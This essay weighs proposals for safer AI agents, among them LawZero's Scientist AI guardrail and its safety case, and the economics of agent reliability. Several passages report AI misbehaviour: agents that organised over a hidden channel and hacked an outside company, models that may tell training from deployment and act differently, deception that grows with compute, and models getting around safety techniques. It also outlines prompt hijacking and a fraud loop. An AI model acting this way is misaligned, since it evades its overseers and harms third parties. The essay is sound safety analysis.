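The most probable theory is that the patch works and makes the hospital safer. A system that acted on its best guess would approve it. Scientist AI blocks it because it also counts the risk from two unlikely theories, which account for nearly all of the total. Engineers could then test the patch with thousands of simulated patients and inspect how it handles records. If they ruled out both problems, the estimated risk would fall to 0.1 percent, below the risk of leaving the flaw alone, and the guardrail would let the patch through.

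People still have to make the difficult choices about which harms to specify and where to set the threshold. The guardrail checks only for specified harms, so this one would not block a patch that quietly sent patients to the wrong clinic. The threshold needs care when doing nothing is dangerous. If the existing flaw carried a 30 percent chance of harm, a rule that let the odds double would allow an action that raised the chance to 46 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

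### Safeguards against hidden goals

A predictor could acquire goals by accident, and the design includes several measures to prevent this. The main one is a training rule called *consequence invariance*. Developers may score the system on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never on the effects its answers have in the world.

Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded the system for its accuracy, they would be rewarding it for causing the failure. Over many forecasts, that could train a system to manipulate events so that its predictions came true. Under the rule, developers could include the bank's failure in the data for a later training run, but they could not use it to reward the current system. They also could not choose between versions of the system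 by comparing their results after release, which is a significant restriction because companies routinely improve products this way.

Even an honest answer can influence what it predicts. An election forecast, for example, might discourage one side's supporters from voting. To avoid this, Scientist AI could forecast what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. A second copy could check whether publishing the forecast would influence the election, and withhold the forecast if so. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder for it to pursue a plan over many answers.

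Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and starting assumptions, and more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. They cite experiments in which current systems, by contrast, became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. But even a system that reached the best solution would be limited by its data. If nothing in the data suggested that a chemical was poisonous, the system could give it a low probability of harm without being deceptive.

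### The formal safety case

LawZero's main published result is a mathematical argument, in the July 2026 paper, about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify a harm and compare a system that uses the Predictor behind a guardrail with one that always declines to answer. They call the Predictor dangerous if the guarded system increases the odds of the harm by more than a limit people have set.

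They then imagine all the Predictors that training could start from and group together those with similar error scores. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. At every point in training:

chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be no more than one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is nearly all of the difficulty.

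For R, they argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 risky exchanges each, the guardrail would have to approve 10,000 harmful messages. If 1 percent of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

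Bengio and colleagues describe that figure as illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. The caveat matters because errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly considered one style of flattery harmless might approve it in all 10,000 messages. If 1 percent of Predictors had that flaw, the fraction would be 1 percent, which is far larger. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their argument, but a systematic mistake could do as much damage as a hidden plan.

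For C, they rely on consequence invariance. Training that never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world does not directly favour the rare Predictors that would cause a particular harm. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the Predictor's own predictions influence the direction. A Predictor that satisfied their condition could not steer the number toward +10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 the same way. It could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple case.

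The argument rests on these main assumptions:

1. Dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar error scores.
2. Training does not make them much more common.
3. Training never rewards effects on the world, and the surrounding software makes decisions by explicit rules that people can audit.
4. Nobody has designed the data or the starting assumptions to steer the system toward harm.

Safety also requires that the probabilities supported by the data reflect the relevant dangers, including the danger that many acceptable actions together cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues raised the same concern about agents whose individual actions look harmless.

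LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is too strong as a general claim, because more accurate predictions would also be more useful to someone planning a fraud. The safety case concerns hidden goals in the Predictor, and LawZero acknowledges that it does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the Predictor.

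Another problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to reveal what it has learned internally. A Predictor might represent a danger in a form that never appears in its written explanations. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. It would be enough if the guardrail blocked an action whenever the system withheld knowledge about it. But a guardrail that leaves out something important can give a reassuringly low estimate of harm without stating anything it represents as false.

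The safety case is valuable mostly because it identifies what would have to be true for a system to be safe, but it does not demonstrate a safe system. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they could not establish on their own that it is small. The paper also states what the data-rewriting software must achieve but provides no algorithm for it, so any company that wanted to adopt the design would have to develop one first.

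### Experiments and money

LawZero has published much more theory than experiment. Its research page lists one experimental study, which tested existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching parts off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

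Developers have used the first type of disturbance in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell the two apart might therefore be able to tell whether it is in training, and behave differently when it is not. This supports the worry that tests can miss bad behaviour in ordinary models, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

The safety case proposes more relevant experiments. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. They could also check whether a Predictor gives the same answer when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "this is true" from "someone said this". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first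 working products in 2027.

LawZero now has the money to attempt this. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that it had US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant. In February 2026 Canada and Germany identified its work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September the two governments announced a commitment of up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

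BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, a Berlin office and dedicated computing facilities in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. This redirects effort on a meaningful scale, although it adds public money for a new direction and takes none from companies that build agents.

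### Whether tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave people to decide and act. Agents are faster at tasks that require action because they don't have to wait for a person, and competition between developers would reward that speed.

His more interesting claim is that agents would also be better at prediction. Learning well involves many choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run next. A system can learn to make these choices better by trying different options and seeing what happens. This is reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train agents. A pure tool would lack these improvements, so it would be less intelligent as well as less useful.

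The evidence since 2016 is mixed. Large language models first became impressive by learning to predict text from fixed datasets, which suggests that prediction alone can produce capable models. Developers then made the models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, and improved them further by letting them search the internet and run code. Branwen's argument looks stronger now than it did when the best-known models only continued text.

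Bengio and colleagues can reply that some of these choices do not require goals in the outside world. Scientist AI does select what to think about, because its Explainer picks which statements are worth considering. Its training rules out only rewards for changing events. People, or separate software with explicit rules, could use its predictions to choose experiments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that his approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

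This answer is reasonable in principle, but only experiments can show whether Scientist AI would perform as well. The 2026 paper argues that it could keep all the information an ordinary language model needs to predict text, using the same data and computing power, but does not test this. Even if the claim is right, Scientist AI would match only the first stage of a modern model's training, and Branwen's argument concerns the gains from the second. LawZero could answer him most convincingly by building a Predictor that competes with agents of similar cost on difficult scientific questions.

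### Putting a predictor in a loop

An honest predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A fraudster could write a short program that generates 1,000 emails, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to persuade a clerk to transfer money, sends the best one, records the reply and starts again. The predictor would still be honest and have no goals, but the whole system would pursue the fraudster's goal, and better predictions would make it more effective.

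Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent someone from using the Predictor in an agent, and they expect useful systems to need some agency. They would put that agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published safety case leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

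Separating the two parts would still be an improvement, because an investigator could find the goal in the fraudster's code, whereas an ordinary agent's goals may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. But the fraudster has no reason to include a guardrail, and anyone with a copy of the Predictor could remove one. The design protects against goals that nobody intended. Protecting against bad intentions would require controlling who can use the Predictor and for what, and a laboratory that released it publicly would lose most of that control.

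### A guardrail for agents needs agents

BetaKit describes Scientist AI as an "AI babysitter for other AIs", a role that is useful only if there are other AIs to supervise. LawZero's first product would therefore accommodate the research on AI agents that Bengio warns about. If it worked, it would make agents safer and easier to sell, and would weaken the case for abandoning them.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and present the guardrail as a pragmatic measure in case society builds highly capable agents despite the risks. That is sensible for anyone who doubts that agents will go away, and it makes the proposal useful even to people who reject their larger argument. It also means that funding LawZero would redirect research away from agents only if the scientific uses of Scientist AI replaced work that agents would otherwise have done.

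The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard for any guardrail to catch. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so a guardrail would have had to distinguish the hacking in the test from an attack on an outside company. It would also have had to detect when many ordinary-looking messages added up to a conspiracy. A guardrail that recognised the outside target could have blocked the attack before it did any damage, but only if OpenAI had installed one in its prototype.

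Wiblin reports that critics also argue that Scientist AI might arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing fast and are so expensive to match. This is a serious problem for the plan to replace agents. It may also affect a guardrail, since a weak Predictor could fail to identify what a much stronger agent was doing. But the Predictor would not always need to be as capable as the agent, because recognising that a program sends patient records to an unknown address can be easier than writing the program.

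### Specific goals and older methods

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to change what researchers aim for, whether or not the resulting systems act on their own. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six ways that talk of artificial general intelligence leads to poor goals. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term for different things and believe they agree. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because they expect it to do everything. They also argue that luck and incentives can make a goal popular even if it isn't the best one available.

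Some critics of AGI as a research goal want more disciplines and affected communities to help choose the specific goals that would replace it. A hospital that asks for earlier detection of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can measure whether it has succeeded and decide how many false alarms to accept. Nobody can do the same for AGI without first defining it. Specific goals would also make it easier to notice when an agent is unnecessary. For example, a system that warns a nurse about sepsis does not need to prescribe the treatment.

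One objection is that general models have often overtaken specialised ones. ARIA abandoned the specialised systems it had planned to fund, largely because commercial models were improving so quickly. But a hospital can use a general model for a specific purpose, so this objection applies less to choosing specific goals than to building specialised systems. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Bengio's, because Scientist AI has one of the most general goals in the field. It is supposed to answer questions about almost anything and eventually help to build superintelligence.

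*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) would keep agents but change how developers build them. Dignum and Dignum argue that developers should use methods from the decades of research on software agents that preceded large language models. One is the belief–desire–intention design, which separately stores what an agent takes to be true, its goals and the plan it has chosen. An agent arranging an employee's business trip might record that a client expects the employee in Milan on Thursday morning, that the trip must cost less than £500, and that it plans to book the Wednesday evening flight. The employee could correct the belief or reject the plan before the agent spent any money.

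Dignum and Dignum also recommend formal rules for communication between agents, and models of institutions that assign roles and obligations. An agent might have to label each message as a request, an offer or a refusal, and only agents in certain roles could give orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves over a channel OpenAI didn't know about. Formal rules would have made it clearer which messages were legitimate, but they would have helped only if OpenAI had also closed off every other channel.

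In theory, these methods make an agent easier to supervise, but the main doubt is whether the agent would follow its recorded plan. In the older systems, programmers wrote the rules that connected beliefs to actions, so the stored plan determined what the agent did. A language model could record one plan and carry out another. Developers could partly address this by having separate code carry out only the recorded plan, much as LawZero would put a guardrail between a prediction and an action. But this would sacrifice some of the flexibility that made language models attractive for building agents.

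## The argument that unreliable agents would be a technological dead end

Bengio's predictor and the older methods that Dignum and Dignum recommend would both take a lot of work. Some of that work may be unnecessary if today's AI agents are going to fail anyway. An agent that books the wrong flight is not much use, and customers may stop paying for it. Agents would then be a technological dead end, a line of development that cannot reach its practical aim however much more people invest in it.

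The full argument has four steps:

1. Agents are unreliable and will remain so.
2. An unreliable agent does not help the people who use it.
3. People do not use unhelpful technology for long.
4. Work on agents therefore leads nowhere.

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* points out that the first step combines the claim that AI is unreliable now with the claim that it will stay unreliable. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim, although in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. But most technologies are unreliable at first, so the argument also needs the second claim, which is much harder to establish.

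Even if all four steps are right, they support two opposite policies. Someone could conclude that companies should quit now, because any further money is wasted and any further agent might break into something, or that governments should leave agents alone, because customers will end the work without a law. The two views differ only on what happens before agents fail. If agents take ten years to fail and harm outsiders throughout, waiting would allow a lot of harm, but if they fail within a year and do little damage, a ban would hardly be worth passing. Waiting also lets people find out if the argument is wrong, which they might never learn after a ban.

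### The market version

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. They think market forces will be mainly responsible for keeping people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

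Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than the dead-end argument. They expect businesses to reject agents that nobody can control and buy ones that somebody can. A company could audit an agent before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the access its task requires, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. They share Lazar's and Cummings's doubts about having a person approve every action, and they warn that a company doing so could lose business to a less safe competitor. That warning is in tension with their prediction, because it implies that the market can reward the less safe product.

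Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they believe that differences in safety caused much of the difference in companies' success. Waymo reportedly introduced its cars cautiously, was open about their performance and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and by the time of the essay it was due to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat its outcome as undecided.

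Four companies are a small sample, and their history doesn't look like a dead end. The careless companies fell behind, but self-driving research continued and Waymo took the lead. If software agents follow the same course, reliable agents will replace unreliable ones and the research will continue. The replacement could take a while, because Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing.

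The comparison with self-driving cars also depends on regulation and on failures being visible. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, but a company generally needs no licence to release a software agent, so regulators have none to revoke. Car crashes are also hard to hide, whereas OpenAI didn't notice when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Australian government wasn't told about the Medicare breach for months. Customers who don't know which developers are careless can't avoid them.

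Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people paid for the accidents, and that they stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. They also acknowledge that even expert buyers can misjudge a product. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that a developer might be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage before it goes out of business, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

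In an August 2026 interview with PBS, Marcus called for rules that would fill some of these gaps. Developers would have to follow best practices, such as monitoring their agents and making sure their sandboxes (sealed test environments) work, and they would face criminal liability if they failed to do so and caused harm. The self-driving comparison would apply fairly well to software agents under such rules, but without them it applies mainly to failures that customers notice and that harm the customers themselves.

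Slow adoption is also weak evidence of a dead end. In *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, Olson (2026) reports that agents arranged just 500 food deliveries and four rides out of 320 million Uber trips in one week. But factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because the large gains came only after owners rebuilt them around the production line. Halfway through that period, a critic could have cited figures to argue that the electric factory was a dead end. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they sidelined neural networks for decades.

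### The scientific version

In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) predicts that agents will eventually be "among the biggest time-savers humanity has ever known" and thinks they are worth researching, but he seriously doubts that large language models can ever provide the foundation for them.

He argues that a language model imitates the words people use when they carry out a task, without understanding the task. Its training text may include thousands of accounts of people deleting databases, but on his view the model has no concept of what deleting one means. Whether it makes a terrible mistake depends on what it imitates. A task with many steps gives it many chances to go wrong, and training a larger model on more text would not solve the problem.

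Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly, as an ordinary computer program does. He guessed in 2025 that such "neurosymbolic" work received 1 percent of AI investment or less. His version of the argument therefore supports redirecting money within agent research but gives no reason to abandon agents as a goal.

His pessimism has held up poorly for coding agents, and anyone who called them a dead end in autumn 2025 would have been wrong within months. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, shared that pessimism in October 2025, when he said of agents, "They just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. The following February, he wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

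In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus now applies that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but he credits its symbolic parts. Leaked source code showed that the program surrounding the model includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, where fixed if-then rules decide what happens next. He takes this as vindication, and he also counts AlphaFold as neurosymbolic.

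He has a point, because ordinary code can make a language model's behaviour much more predictable. But Karpathy attributed the sudden improvement to the models, which he found more coherent and persistent over long tasks. Developers could test the two explanations by running a new model in the old program and an old model in the new one, but Marcus doesn't report such a comparison. His broad definition also makes his original prediction harder to test, since almost every agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code. And if he is right about why Claude Code works, a company found the solution while building agents, so that work was not a dead end.

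By November 2026 his claim had become more economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that one can argue reliability is improving, but says it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing. He points to falling share prices and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Even if a crash showed that investors had paid too much, it would not show that agents can't work, because a company can go bankrupt building something useful.

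### How errors accumulate

Marcus's point about tasks with many steps has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the task succeeds only if all *n* steps do. Then:

chance that the task succeeds = *p*ⁿ

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
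| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right would fail at nearly two-thirds of tasks with 100 steps. At 1,000 steps, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

The same arithmetic can support optimism. Raising the success rate of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely show up on a test of short questions, yet it would let an agent complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that seemingly small improvements in models can have large practical effects. Compounding errors therefore lead to a dead end only if per-step accuracy stops improving, which the formula gives no reason to expect.

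The argument also assumes that every step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The paper states both assumptions, but they are strong, and real tasks are less uniform. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents controlling a physical body can break down after a small number of actions, while agents using websites can cope with a similar number. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor predictor of when an agent will fail.

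The second assumption matters more. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step ends well is then:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If the chance *p* of getting each step right is 99 percent and the agent repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but repairing most of them has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

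The assumption of independence also fails, because one mistake can cause others. If an agent arranging a trip to Milan misreads Thursday as Tuesday, it will book the wrong flight, hotel and taxi. All three errors follow from the misread date, but the formula treats them as independent. The outcome depends mostly on whether the agent notices its mistake. If it sees that the client's calendar is empty on Tuesday, for example, it can correct the date and then make all three bookings properly.

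Current agents often fail to catch and correct their own mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), several language models classified every mistake in agents' failed runs, separating new errors from the consequences of earlier ones. The first mistake was most often one of reasoning or planning, and agents rarely caught and corrected it. In 84.1 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only the end of the work could easily approve it. The language models that classified the mistakes may miss some of the same errors that agents miss, but the pattern suggests that error recovery has plenty of room to improve. Many researchers are working on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks, lists 245 of them under recovery.

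Some agents already do better than the pessimistic version of the formula would allow. *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, reports that the model Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5 percent of tasks when limited to 100 steps and 76.5 percent when limited to 200. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the lower limit had stopped runs that were going well. But about 58 percent of the tasks still incomplete at 100 steps were perfect by 200. If the model had a 99 percent chance of getting each step right and could not recover from errors, fewer than 37 percent of tasks that long would succeed. It must therefore have made fewer errors than that or repaired many of them.

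*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Its method breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces so that each agent can focus on a single step. To have even a 50 percent chance of finishing a million steps, a system can leave only about seven errors uncorrected per ten million. This result shows that language models do not inevitably fail at long tasks. It is less encouraging for tasks such as planning a wedding, whose steps nobody can list in advance. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that dividing a task more finely can backfire, because the instructions for each piece may no longer match what the work requires.

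### When an unreliable agent is worth using

The second step of the dead-end argument, from unreliable to unhelpful, fails whenever people can check results cheaply. Suppose an agent writes a correct spreadsheet formula only 30 percent of the time, and a user can test each attempt in a second. If she asks for ten attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Someone who stops at the first correct formula will need between three and four attempts on average, which makes an agent that fails most of the time quite useful.

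Retrying works only if an agent's failures vary from one attempt to the next. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan points out that "70 percent accuracy" can describe an agent that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks or one that has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. He considers the first great for a business, which can give it only the tasks it handles well, and the second pretty useless. But when results are easy to check, the second agent benefits from retries, while the first keeps failing at the same tasks. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two.

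The check also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct formula but also 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the user would accept 300 correct formulas and 35 wrong ones, so about one in ten accepted formulas would be wrong. More attempts would not help, because she would stop at the first formula that passed.

Artanis' *I need to eat (some of) my words* is a partial retraction by someone who had used the compounding argument two years earlier to call AI a bubble. Programming has unusually good checks for errors. When an agent writes faulty code, the interpreter (the program that runs the code) often rejects it and reports what went wrong, so the agent can fix the error and try again. An agent that emails the wrong person gets no such report, and may learn of the mistake only when somebody complains, too late to take the message back. Even in programming, the interpreter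 doesn't catch every mistake, since code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

Whether to delegate a task depends on what success is worth and what failure costs. Let *B* be the benefit of success, *L* the loss from failure and *c* the cost of running the agent, including any time that people spend checking its work. The average gain from delegating is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

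Delegation pays when this is above zero, which happens when:

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*)

If success is worth £100, failure costs £50 and running the agent costs £10, the agent needs to succeed more than 40 percent of the time. The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of failure:

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed, if *B* = £100 and *c* = £10 |
|---|---|
| £0 | 10% |
| £50 | 40% |
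| £1,000 | 92% |
| £10,000 | 99.1% |

The same agent can therefore be useful for one job and a liability for another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why tools that research a topic and write a report had proved more useful than agents that shop. Narayanan attributes this largely to the consequences of errors, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money. In his 2026 talk, he offers a rule of thumb that fits the table: for now, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or suitable for high stakes, but only two of these at once.

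Checking can make a risky task worthwhile. Suppose a failure would cost £1,000, but a £20 check would reduce that loss to £50 by catching mistakes early. The check would lower the success rate an agent needs to break even from 92 to 53 percent. If the check cost £90, it would use up the entire benefit of the task, and even a perfect agent would not be worth running.

The formula also shows how an agent can sell well while doing more harm than good. In the earlier example, the customer loses £50 from a failure. If each failure also costs other people £400, an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time earns the customer an average of £30 per task but costs other people an average of £160. The customer will keep using it. If the customer had to pay for all the damage, the success rate needed to make the agent worth using would rise from 40 to 84 percent. A policy of leaving matters to the market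 would fail to remove agents with success rates between those two figures.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

In a conversation published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan what evidence would make him expect AI to affect the world sooner. She described a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights, worked without special setup, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied that this "would definitely be a big shift".

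Cotra asked Narayanan about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. He said that would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. He also said he would be impressed if work done mostly in a laboratory produced a real-world ability, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client. That would count against his view that agents have to learn much of their work on the job, which takes years.

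By late 2026 assistants had met part of this test. In February, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that always-on assistants such as OpenClaw still needed watching. According to Olson, Meta's assistant Muse later reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, and more than a quarter of them used it daily. Narayanan had predicted that many people would use an assistant that passed his test. But Muse fell short of simply working, because it could not use services from Apple, Amazon or several large banks, and some users found themselves checking that it had read a bill correctly or put the right items in a shopping cart.

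Coding agents come closer to meeting another standard Narayanan set. He told Cotra that if developers overcame all the main barriers within one or two years, "even for one application", he would want to understand how they had done it so quickly, and he would significantly change his assessment. Programmers adopted coding agents very fast. But his list of barriers included hidden instructions that hijack an agent, which remain a problem. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) treats coding agents as another normal technology. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan reported that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

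Cotra suggested that this slow progress might not last. She thinks agents may lack one or two particular abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own errors, and that reliability could improve quickly once they reach human level at these. Narayanan still considered a long, gradual process most likely but agreed that it was "not logically required".

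## The argument that commercial incentives keep agents in development

Customers are buying more AI agents despite their unreliability, which suggests that the technology is not a dead end. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports that the research company Gartner expects spending on agentic AI to rise by 139 percent in 2026, to $206.5 billion. Developers take such figures as evidence that agents help the people who pay for them. Critics reply that money can sustain a technology even when it does little for society or harms it. Both sides expect development to continue unless someone intervenes, which only the critics consider a problem.

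### Revenue and spending

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. In the three months to 30 September 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, compared with 144 percent from the first to the second.

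Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blames the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than power it secures for several years. Its expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and without those it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge made because its convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) had become more valuable.

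Anthropic's revenue therefore covered about 97 percent of its operating expenses, so customers, rather than investors, are paying for most of its operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. However, some of the revenue comes from selling access to models that only answer questions, rather than from agents.

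Figures for the whole market are rougher. Gartner's estimate would make agents about 8 percent of the $2.59 trillion it expects people to spend on all AI in 2026, a total reported in Blake's *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (2026). Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimates that all enterprise AI spending had reached $176.8 billion by September, up from $33 billion the year before, according to Blake's *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (2026). Both firms find very fast growth, but they must be counting different things, because Gartner's figure for agents alone is higher than Menlo's figure for all enterprise AI.

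### The developers' case

Companies that sell agents emphasize how much work the agents do for people. Clay Bavor and Bret Taylor of Sierra, one such company, write that while applications help you do your work, "agents get the work done for you". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes them and describes a man who built a $1.8 billion company with his brother. He used AI tools to set up the shop, generate advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. He probably does benefit from the software, since he kept it even though he paid for its mistakes himself.

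Developers also expect the benefits to become much cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper's examples of what almost anyone could then afford include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. It calls this "cognitive industrialization", which would not require models more capable than today's. Customers may not see the full saving, because they also give agents longer and more complicated work. Gartner predicts that the computing cost of a typical agent workflow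 will rise more than fivefold through 2028.

Research has clearly made agents more capable, but the claim that it makes them safer has weaker support, even in developers' own statements. Anthropic tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so giving up agents could slow safety research. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that misaligned models could undermine that research. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and the company says it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Anthropic does not promise investors that safety will keep up with capability.

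Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company with this purpose might stop building agents if it thought they were too dangerous, but its customers could then buy them from competitors that cared less about safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic is willing to accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but it thinks other measures to slow development have to cover the whole industry. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI.

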